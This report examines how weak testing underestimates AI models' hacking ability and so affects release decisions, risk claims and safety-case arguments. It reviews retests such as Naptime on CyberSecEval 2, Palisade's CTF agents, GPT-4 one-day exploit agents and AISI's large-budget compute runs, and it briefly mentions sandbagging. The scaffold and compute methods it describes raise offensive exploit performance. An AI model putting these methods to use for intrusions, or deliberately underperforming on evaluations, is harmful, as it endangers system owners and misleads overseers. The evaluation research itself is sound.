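# How underestimates of AI hacking ability affect release decisions and public risk claims

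## How a cyber test score becomes a release decision

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Security teams use that ability to fix their own systems, but criminals and states can use it to break into other people's. Before a new model is released, its developer, and sometimes a government institute, therefore runs a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do to judge what harm it could enable. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and under what safeguards, as well as public statements about how dangerous AI hacking has become.

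A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. Evaluators choose the prompts, tools, number of tries and computing budget. The effort they put into getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. Underelicitation means testing with so little of that effort that the score falls below what a capable user could obtain. Evaluators may then conclude that a model cannot break into a network when it could do so with good tools.

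### The tests and their settings

The most common test format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that these tasks are easy to score automatically because the model either captures the string or does not. One weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is that the model receives an explicit objective, whereas a real intruder works with more ambiguity. Another is that some successes may come from published solutions in the training data.

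In a vulnerability-reproduction test, evaluators give the model a vulnerability, so it doesn't have to find one, and ask it to write a program that triggers or exploits the flaw. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of a single model, is one such test. The task resembles that of an attacker who starts from a one-day, a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere. Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, is harder.

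In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the model attempts a whole multi-step attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to copying data out of a protected internal database. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges are closer to real intrusions than puzzles are, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that they usually lack defenders.

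Three settings shape the score in all these formats. The first is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory, runs each command it writes, and returns the output so the model can decide what to try next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators used a standard loop of this kind for The Last Ones, with a common collection of security tools and an added routine that condensed the model's earlier work so that long runs could continue.

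The number of attempts matters because models succeed inconsistently. A model that solves a task in 5% of tries has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. The 40% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry.

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens, and it serves as a measure of compute used. A small budget ends the attempt early, which affects long tasks most. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

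AISI also combines results from many tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The time horizon depends on all the settings above.

### Where the score goes

A score usually first appears in the developer's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safety measures at release. There the developer compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. These thresholds are described in words, so someone has to decide what share of solved CTF tasks would correspond to each one. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's summary of OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or that automates the discovery and exploitation of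 operationally relevant vulnerabilities. The Forum advises its members to combine several evaluations, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

A paper's conclusion can be much broader than the test score behind it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 CTF tasks, including one of the 12 hard ones. The paper's summary of results then makes a claim about current frontier AI in general, that it mainly makes attackers faster and lets them work at larger scale, and does not give them breakthrough abilities. That claim also drew on a study of more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, but its test evidence came from a single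 model in a single set-up.

A high rating has visible consequences. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the step above "High", when it released the model on 5 November 2026, and gave access only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The effect of a low rating is harder to notice because the model is released without such limits.

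Governments use the same kind of evidence to judge how quickly the threat is growing and how soon defenders must prepare. AISI publishes a trend in cyber time horizons from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit that keeps models comparable. It has warned that no single benchmark result measures capability precisely, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* repeated the warning. A threat assessment that summarizes the trend in one sentence can easily leave out such caveats.

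The third use is a judgment that a model is safe to publish as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Here a developer may also appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. The developer can argue that publishing the new model changes little if it scores no higher than models already in circulation. But underelicitation can distort this comparison even when both models take the same test. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do, so a test with too little compute underestimates the newer model more and narrows the measured gap.

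### The rule-out argument

All three uses depend on a rule-out claim, a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability or falls below a threshold. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and people who write about them call the reasoning behind a rule-out claim an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a system that is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. The full argument needs four premises.

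1. *Elicitation.* The test drew out what the model can do.
2. *Attackers.* Nobody who gets hold of the model will do better with it than the testers did.
3. *Threshold.* Ability below the threshold means acceptable risk.
4. *Correction.* If the judgment turns out wrong, the developer can reverse the decision.

Underelicitation undermines the elicitation premise. To meet that premise for sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools, scaffold and extra training on relevant examples until the gains tail off and no avoidable failures remain. For unskilled attackers, they accept a lighter effort. They treat sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as a separate problem, and in 2024 thought it very unlikely in the models of that time.

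That allowance makes sense only because of the premise about attackers, since a weak test does no harm if every attacker is weaker still. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Developers have some advantages, because they can test a version without safety training or train it specifically for the dangerous task. But a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on. The commentary *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that sophisticated attackers probably have better tools than the public kits researchers can study, so tests with those kits give at best a lower bound on what attackers can do. Attackers also keep working after the testers have stopped.

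A danger threshold based on CTF scores can be wrong in either direction. A CTF score is a proxy, and it is meaningful only if people have measured how novices and professionals do on the same tasks without the model. The proxy can also exaggerate the danger. In late 2025, the testing company Irregular reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models were strong on narrow, well-defined tasks but still depended on humans for planning in messy environments. This is the best reason not to treat every underestimated CTF score as an underestimated threat. Evaluators who worry about underestimating the danger can keep a safety margin between the measured score and the level they treat as dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this and reading results as lower bounds.

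For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the case for release relies heavily on the correction premise, that the developer can fix mistakes later. The developer can monitor use, tighten filters, close accounts or take the model offline, and Goemans and colleagues include monitoring and an emergency shutdown plan in their template. They also note that harm may occur before the developer responds, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. The premise fails for open weights because nobody can recall the copies. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) starts from that loss of control. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), accept that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere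 once other organisations hold the weights. The estimate made before publication then has to hold for every scaffold that anyone builds later, however far the price of compute falls.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart describe a successful break-in on a cyber test as a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model can do at least that much. A rule-out claim needs an upper bound, a level the model will not exceed no matter who uses it. A failed test doesn't supply one, because the model might succeed with other tools, more tries or a larger budget. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of flaw. With a better scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model reached 100% over several attempts.

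A success can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer or the ability may not carry over to other settings. Once evaluators have ruled out memorisation, though, later failures don't show that the model lacks the ability it demonstrated.

How much is a failure worth, then? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for tests of harmful output that applies equally well to hacking. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure brings out the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that the procedure registers a success with a model that lacks it. After *n* independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by

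[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a capable model succeeds 90% of the time (q₁ = 0.9) and an incapable one 10% (q₀ = 0.1), a single failure divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. With a poor scaffold, those rates might be 12% and 10% (invented figures), and ten failures in a row would lower the odds by only about a fifth. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the same missing tool causes all ten failures, they provide closer to one failure's worth of evidence than ten.

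Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capability, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. Kaur finds that a failed test can still be strong evidence of inability if a capable model would probably have passed it. Kaur's result is more useful for release decisions, because developers rarely wait for proof, but it depends on q₁, the probability that a capable model would pass the test. Developers seldom know q₁, though they could estimate it by running the same set-up on a model that others have already shown to be capable.

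Plotting success against token budget, as AISI recommends, can partly show whether a test score underestimates a model. If the curve is still rising when the run stops, the score is a lower bound. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with Irregular, gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, an increase that could put it over a threshold. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold used in the test.

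### When a later result contradicts an earlier claim

Later tests often give higher scores than earlier ones, but most of these increases don't show whether the earlier testers made a mistake. A later result contradicts a rule-out claim only if it meets all of the following conditions.

A later score shows that an earlier one was an underestimate only if both come from the same model version. Irregular reports that top scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, but different models produced those scores, so the rise doesn't show that the early scores were too low. On Irregular's own hard tasks, success rose from near zero to roughly 60% during 2025, but models, training data and scaffolds all changed, and the company does not separate their effects.

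Later evidence must also bear on the original claim. It could undermine "The model offers attackers little new ability", but not "The model solved 11 of 50 tasks in this set-up". The more general the original wording, the more later evidence can count against it.

Finally, the difference must come from the test set-up, and an attacker must be able to reproduce it. A public tool or a few more attempts clearly meet this condition. A larger token budget often does too, since runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. Extra training meets it for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can do it, but may not for a hosted model whose developer keeps such training to itself.

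Three verdicts cover the possible outcomes.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | Every condition holds, and the new result shows the ability that the claim denied or crosses the threshold that the claim placed out of reach. |
| Weakened | The same model does materially better, but stays below the threshold, or the cause of the gain or an attacker's access to it remains in doubt. |
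| Not contradicted | The new result concerns a different model or a different claim, or the retest finds nothing materially new. |

A claim that nobody has retested also counts as "not contradicted", which is a much weaker compliment than "confirmed".

In an invented example, a developer tests a model called Larch 2 on 40 CTF tasks, with one attempt per task, 2 million tokens and no debugging tool. Larch 2 solves 4. The developer has set its threshold at 20, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so its system card states that the model is well below the dangerous level, and the developer publishes the weights. Three months later, an outside team runs the same weights on the same tasks with a free debugger, ten attempts and 20 million tokens. If Larch 2 solves 23, the claim is contradicted. If it solves 13, the claim is weakened, because the margin below the threshold has shrunk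 from 16 tasks to 7 and another team with a better scaffold might eliminate it. If the team had instead tested the newer Larch 3, and that model had solved 30, the result would not affect the claim about Larch 2.

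## The same models retested with better tools

Several teams have run real versions of the Larch 2 retest, keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. The best documented case started with a benchmark that Meta published in April 2024 and a team at Google rebuilt two months later.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, gave language models small vulnerable programs and asked for an input that would exploit each one. The programs covered text constraints, database injection, buffer overflows and other memory errors. The team generated most of them at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. It averaged each model's scores over several attempts, so a published score estimates what one attempt achieves.

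No model did well. Most scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, and GPT-4, one of the better models on database injection, scored only 20% on it. The team concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but expected scores to rise as models got better at programming.

In Meta's test, each model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single field in JSON, a structured text format, containing the input that would break the program. It could not write out any reasoning before answering, and it never saw what its input did. Meta used GPT-4 Turbo because plain GPT-4 did not support JSON output.

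Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Human researchers guess, test the guess and revise it. The two built a scaffold called Naptime that lets a model work in the same way. It has four tools:

- a code browser, for looking up functions and the places that use them
- a Python interpreter, for exact calculations and for generating inputs
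- a debugger, for running the program and inspecting its state
- a reporter, which submits an answer to an automatic check of whether the exploit worked

The model could reason at length, and each run lasted up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but this was inefficient, so they started many independent runs and counted the best result.

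Project Zero first repeated Meta's test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on buffer overflows, compared with 0.05 in Meta's paper, and 0.16 on the other memory errors, the same as in the paper. An unannounced change in the model between April and June therefore probably doesn't explain the later results. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The memory corruption rows come from Project Zero's rerun after it corrected a flaw in those tasks.

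| Test and set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's format | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's format with a crash detector | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

### What produced the gain on buffer overflows

In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a space too small to hold it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Meta gave half credit for overwriting the target and full credit for writing the required value into it.

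GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt in Meta's format and 1.00 with twenty attempts in Naptime. Switching to Naptime first adds 0.69, and the extra attempts then add 0.29. Allowing the extra attempts first adds 0.18, and switching to Naptime then adds 0.80. Naptime therefore accounts for about 70% to 82% of the 0.98 gain, depending on the order.

Even that is an understatement, because every success in Glazunov and Brand's reruns of Meta's format earned only half credit. A model could earn half credit by producing an input whose length fell within a four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied a lot between attempts, so with more tries it hit the range more often. Twenty attempts raised its score tenfold without producing a complete exploit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50 with this approach. GPT-4 Turbo needed the tools to produce complete solutions.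 With them it usually succeeded, and extra attempts made it succeed every time.

The prompt also mattered. Meta's instructions never mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory error, and Naptime at first left this out too. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining the goal, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 at twenty attempts.

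Project Zero described the overall improvement as "up to 20x". That figure comes from dividing Naptime's score of 1.00, achieved with up to ten attempts, by the 0.05 in Meta's paper, which is a single-attempt average. The ratio is about 35 with one attempt on each side and Project Zero's own baseline, and 5 with twenty attempts on each side. Because it depends heavily on a baseline score close to zero, it should not be applied to other tests. The maximum score is 1.00, so a model that already scores 0.30 cannot improve twentyfold.

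### The flawed memory corruption tasks

The second group of tests asked the model to crash a program by misusing its memory. Because crashes did not reproduce consistently, Project Zero added AddressSanitizer, a checker that stops a program when it detects a memory error. That change alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, without giving the model any new tools. The original score was probably low partly because the test had failed to register some crashes.

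Naptime then reached 0.76 at twenty attempts, which Project Zero compares with an earlier 0.24 in its introduction. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 presumably belongs to another model. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) repeat the rise from 24% to 76% as if it were a simple before-and-after result.

Naptime's score of 0.76 was also too high. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the generated programs contained a helper function that aborted on any unexpected character, so a model could crash them without finding the intended flaw. After they removed this shortcut and reran everything, Naptime's score fell to 0.55. The score in Meta's format with the crash detector fell from 0.42 to 0.32 at twenty attempts, so Naptime's advantage shrank from 0.34 to 0.23.

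On the corrected tasks, the scaffold made little difference to a single attempt (0.32 against 0.26). The gap widened with repeated attempts, because Meta's format stopped improving after ten while Naptime continued to gain. An evaluator who saw only the flat curve might have mistaken 0.32, the limit of that format, for the model's limit.

Naptime's own curve was flattening by then. If each task had offered a 32% chance of success per run, twenty runs would have solved practically all of them. The actual score was 0.55, so there were nearly half of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo would almost never solve with this scaffold, however often it tried.

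### Two verdicts on Meta's conclusion

The retest contradicts Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo. It used Meta's tasks and, as far as anyone can tell, the same model. The improvement came from ordinary tools that a competent attacker would have. On buffer overflows, Meta's score was too low by almost the full range of the scale.

Project Zero's retests weakened Meta's judgment that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. They removed much of the evidence for that judgment, though Project Zero still agreed with a good part of it. Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. Their tests always contain a bug, and the model always reaches it through the command line, whereas much of real research consists of deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker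 could control there.

Bhatt and colleagues at Meta wrote that reliable success on their tests would mean that models had "made a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo soon got a perfect score on one group of those tests, yet Project Zero still called the research it could do "rather basic". Meta had therefore underestimated the model's ability and overestimated what a high score would mean. These errors partly cancelled out, so Meta's conclusion held up better than the score it was based on. Project Zero did not retest the text constraint and database injection tasks, which also counted toward Meta's average.

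Attitudes have changed a lot since then, although the models are also much newer. By April 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek expected coding agents to drastically change exploit development within months. Willison (2026) quotes the essay in which he wrote this in *3rd April 2026*.

### Palisade and the high-school hacking tasks

Naptime is a specialised tool built by professional vulnerability researchers. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research tested how well simple techniques would work on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. Earlier teams had reported success rates of 40% for GPT-4, 29% for Google's Gemini 1.0 and 72% for EnIGMA, an elaborate agent. Palisade's best agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, with five attempts per task.

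Most of that comparison is between different models. Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o to reason and act, and OpenAI's o1-preview to plan. Palisade never tested Gemini, so its results cannot show that Google DeepMind underestimated Gemini 1.0. For Gemini, the claim that earlier studies "did not access the full extent of models' capabilities" goes further than the evidence.

Palisade's internal comparisons do hold the model fixed. With the benchmark's original agent, which allowed ten actions and kept only a short memory of recent output, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. Palisade then made the following changes:

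- It let the agent see its full history, with longer excerpts of each command's output.
- It raised the limit to 30 turns. Agents had often found the hidden string and run out of turns before submitting it.
- It installed common security tools and the Python packages that the model had tried to use.
- It used a feature that forces the model's output into a valid format.
- It asked the model to write down a thought before each action (a method called ReAct) and to make a plan partway through.

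With GPT-4o doing everything, including the planning, the better scaffold solved 79 of 85 tasks in five attempts, 36 more than the old scaffold solved in ten. Allowing ten attempts with the old scaffold had added only 17 tasks. For the older GPT-4, extra attempts alone raised the total from 40 to 53.

No single change explains the gain. When Palisade removed one improvement at a time from its best agent, the number of tasks solved fell by two to eight, and the output format mattered most. A more complicated method that explored several solution paths in parallel did no better than the simple agent. The EnIGMA paper had credited interactive tools for its agent's performance, but Palisade's agent scored higher without any. An evaluator could have obtained most of this improvement with modest effort, which makes the early low scores harder to defend.

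The 95% result may be inflated. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, most of them because they relied on internet resources that no longer worked. If those count as failures, the result is 81 of 100. The team also developed its agent while watching its performance on the 85 tasks used for the result, so the agent may be partly fitted to them.

The other concern is that the agent had memorised some answers. When Palisade told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, and Palisade thought those tasks were easy. But in one case the agent went to a website from a different task and submitted that task's answer. Discounting all nine would still leave at least 72 of 85, though the check cannot find every memorised answer. Memorisation is still a poor explanation for the difference between the two scaffolds, because both used GPT-4o.

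Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier research suggesting that frontier models "cannot do cybersecurity". High-school puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the researchers recommend harder sets for future work. The result does support the narrower conclusions that the published figure of 40% for GPT-4 was too low and that low results on this benchmark in 2023 and 2024 were poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

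### GPT-4 and published vulnerabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) relies on expert judgment and gives no score. OpenAI hired outside security specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It "performed poorly at building exploits" for the vulnerabilities identified. OpenAI attributed the model's limits to its tendency to make things up and its small context window.

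In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported very different results in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 of them from the public CVE catalogue of known flaws, and reproduced each in an isolated environment. Their agent, written in 91 lines of code, gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter, web search and a long prompt urging it to be creative and not give up.

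GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts when given the public description of each flaw. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time, so repetition can account for the whole difference between 40% and 87%. Nine weaker models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. Each run cost about $3.52, or $8.80 per successful exploit.

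Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%). It identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases, but tended to settle on one type of attack and keep trying variations of it. Fang and colleagues suspected that a planning component and helper agents would help.

Within weeks, the security researcher Chris Rohlf rejected the paper's conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. An agent with web search could have looked them up. On this view, GPT-4 was assembling existing material, and the description helped by telling it what to search for. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the published exploit contains.

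Fang and colleagues could have tested this by switching web search off and keeping the description, but they report no such run. Nobody else could check either, because the team withheld its prompts at OpenAI's request and did not publish the agent's code or logs. The agent succeeded on 9 of the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 can't have memorised those, but the agent could still have relied on web search.

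Rohlf's criticism also suggests that the agent had weaknesses. One of its two failures was a web application that it could not navigate, which Rohlf thought a better browser connection would fix. The other involved a description in Chinese, which GPT-4 explained correctly when Rohlf asked. The 87% may therefore overstate GPT-4's skill at writing exploits and still understate what an attacker with a search engine could do with the model. A copied exploit works as well for an attacker as an original one, but the difference matters a great deal when judging what the model adds to existing tools.

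The study's title announced autonomous exploitation, but ITPro reported the same experiment under the headline *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*.

Fang and colleagues' result does not meet the conditions for overturning OpenAI's statement. They report that their GPT-4 had a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, months after OpenAI published the system card, so the outside specialists had tested an earlier version. Their result also depends on web search and on a prompt that nobody else has seen. Still, OpenAI kept selling newer models under the name GPT-4, and a reader who applied the 2023 description to them in April 2024 may well have been misled.

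### From one agent to a team

The same research group soon tested its suspicion about planning. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) compared the single agent with a team, using the same version of GPT-4 for both. In the team, a planner explores the website, and a manager assigns specialist agents, each with tools and documents for one kind of attack. The benchmark had 14 web vulnerabilities published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers call them zero-days because the agents were not told about them, although the flaws were already public. They also made sure the team's agents did not look the flaws up online, which answers part of Rohlf's criticism.

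The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, twice the rate of the single agent without descriptions. It succeeded on 18% of individual attempts, 4.3 times the single agent's rate. These ratios rest on few successes. Five attempts on each of 14 flaws make 70 runs, so the percentages correspond to roughly 13 successes for the team and 3 for the single agent.

Zhu and colleagues then found that removing either the specialists or the documents from the system cut the success rate per attempt by about half. When they picked specialists at random instead of letting a planner choose, the rate fell by a factor of 13, which corresponds to a single success. Fang and colleagues had read their 7% as a sign that finding a flaw is much harder than exploiting it. The results still support that reading, since an agent given the description did 1.8 times better than the team, but part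 of the apparent inability came from the single-agent design.

Progress on this kind of task since then has come with new models. Anthropic has reported that its Claude Mythos Preview autonomously built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox security patches. That result comes from a different model, so it doesn't show whether testers underestimated GPT-4.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Newer work confirms that scaffolds still matter, but it is hard to find a successor to Naptime in which outsiders retest a current model that scored low on its developer's cyber evaluation and change only the tools.

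The study closest in design is a joint exercise by several national AI safety institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The institutes ran two models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF and varied the prompts and tools, for example by removing the Python tool or the command line. They also read the transcripts for signs that an agent had given up, followed implausible approaches or failed to call its tools correctly. Reading transcripts can reveal a scaffold problem before anyone builds a better scaffold, and Palisade found the problem with its turn limit this way.

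*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested an agent with two additions, a store of hacking knowledge and a more interactive environment. Without the knowledge store, the agent solved 14 fewer InterCode-CTF tasks. On some tasks, versions with parts removed did worse than the plain baseline, so adding only part of a scaffold can lower performance.

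Fuller numbers exist for ordinary programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where "harness" is another word for scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On a related benchmark, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. These differences are smaller than Naptime's 69-point gain at one attempt, probably because Meta's format had no tools, while evaluators in 2026 usually start from a reasonable agent. Large gaps still occur, and the same paper cites swings of nearly 48 points for single models.

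Some models gain very little from better tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to raise the cyber performance of the open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They gave it a browser, trained it further on hacking tasks and let it choose among several candidate actions at each step, but its performance barely improved. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4% of cases. The researchers attribute the small gains to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training in using tools, which left less room for improvement.

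Developers now acknowledge the problem in their own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the model's hacking ability "competent but clearly bounded" after 50 capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, but says a stronger harness could raise the score materially. If so, "clearly bounded" describes Beam only with the harness used in those tests.

### Limits of the retest design

A retest with better tools raises the lower bound on a model's ability, and the next scaffold may raise it again. Scores at or near the maximum, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 on buffer overflows and Palisade's 95%, are especially uninformative because they leave little or no room for improvement and don't show how the model would do on harder tasks.

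The Naptime study also doesn't show which of its additions mattered, because Glazunov and Brand introduced reasoning, tools, feedback and automatic checking together. They tested only the one-sentence prompt change separately, so their tables don't show whether a debugger is essential or whether room to reason would have been enough.

The average gain across published retests probably overstates how much an ordinary evaluation underestimates a model's capabilities. Researchers choose benchmarks on which scores look suspiciously low, and a team whose new scaffold doesn't improve the results has less reason to write it up. The gpt-oss result became public because OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model.

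Counting the best of several attempts is realistic only if failures have no consequences for the attacker, as when they are breaking a program on their own computer. Against a live network, nineteen failed attempts might alert the defenders before the twentieth succeeds, so a score of 1.00 at twenty attempts could overstate the threat.

A better scaffold can also change which model looks more dangerous. In Meta's format at twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. With Naptime they scored 0.21 and 1.00. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02 in Meta's format, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 0.99 with Naptime. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites similar reversals in other kinds of agent tests. Equal scores in one set-up are therefore weak support for a marginal-risk argument unless the models also score about the same with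 other tools.

According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that carries out every critical step raises the average score but also makes strong and weak models look alike. Evaluators who want to know what a new model adds should therefore test it and its predecessor with more than one scaffold.

None of the 2024 retests gave the models very long runs. Naptime normally stopped after 16 steps. When Glazunov and Brand allowed Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps on the uncorrected memory corruption tasks, its score at twenty attempts rose from 0.60 to 0.76 with the same tools.

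## Raising the compute budget on the same tasks

Doubling Gemini 1.5 Pro's step limit was a side experiment on small generated programs. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a much larger test of the same idea. They gave models far more compute than usual on private hacking tasks.

### Runs of 50 million tokens

Evaluators end a run after a fixed number of tokens, turns, minutes or dollars to keep tests affordable and comparable. This does little harm if models that haven't succeeded by then would rarely succeed with a larger budget. According to AISI, that was mostly true until late 2025. Older models lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs cost more but rarely helped.

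The usual limits are fairly small. In the national institutes' joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the baseline was 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the institutes only extrapolated beyond 5 million. AISI raised the limit to 50 million. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action by the model and the response to it. Each organisation ran some of its own tasks on leading models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI kept the long runs going with context compaction, the same kind of condensing routine as on The Last Ones, and Irregular did something similar.

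Older and newer models both improved substantially with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of about 70 tasks, that is five or six that would have seemed too hard for every model under the lower limit.

Long runs were still cheap. None of AISI's runs cost as much as $60, and Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. At AISI's average of about $10, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, so price alone doesn't explain why a developer would stop at 2.5 million tokens.

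### What each doubling adds

AISI found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that every doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(T) = S(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here S(T) is the success rate at budget T, T₀ is a starting budget, and b is the gain per doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings.

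AISI illustrates the formula with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The model gains about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget, so reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. That is about 130 million more than at 30%, whereas going from 5% to 30% takes 48 million more.

An evaluator who extends a test only slightly can mistake a curve of this shape for a plateau. With the same invented numbers, going from 40 million to 50 million tokens adds less than two points, but a further doubling would add more than five. The formula must eventually break down, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, expects returns to extra spending to diminish faster for AI agents than for humans on most current tasks.

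### How AISI drew the curves

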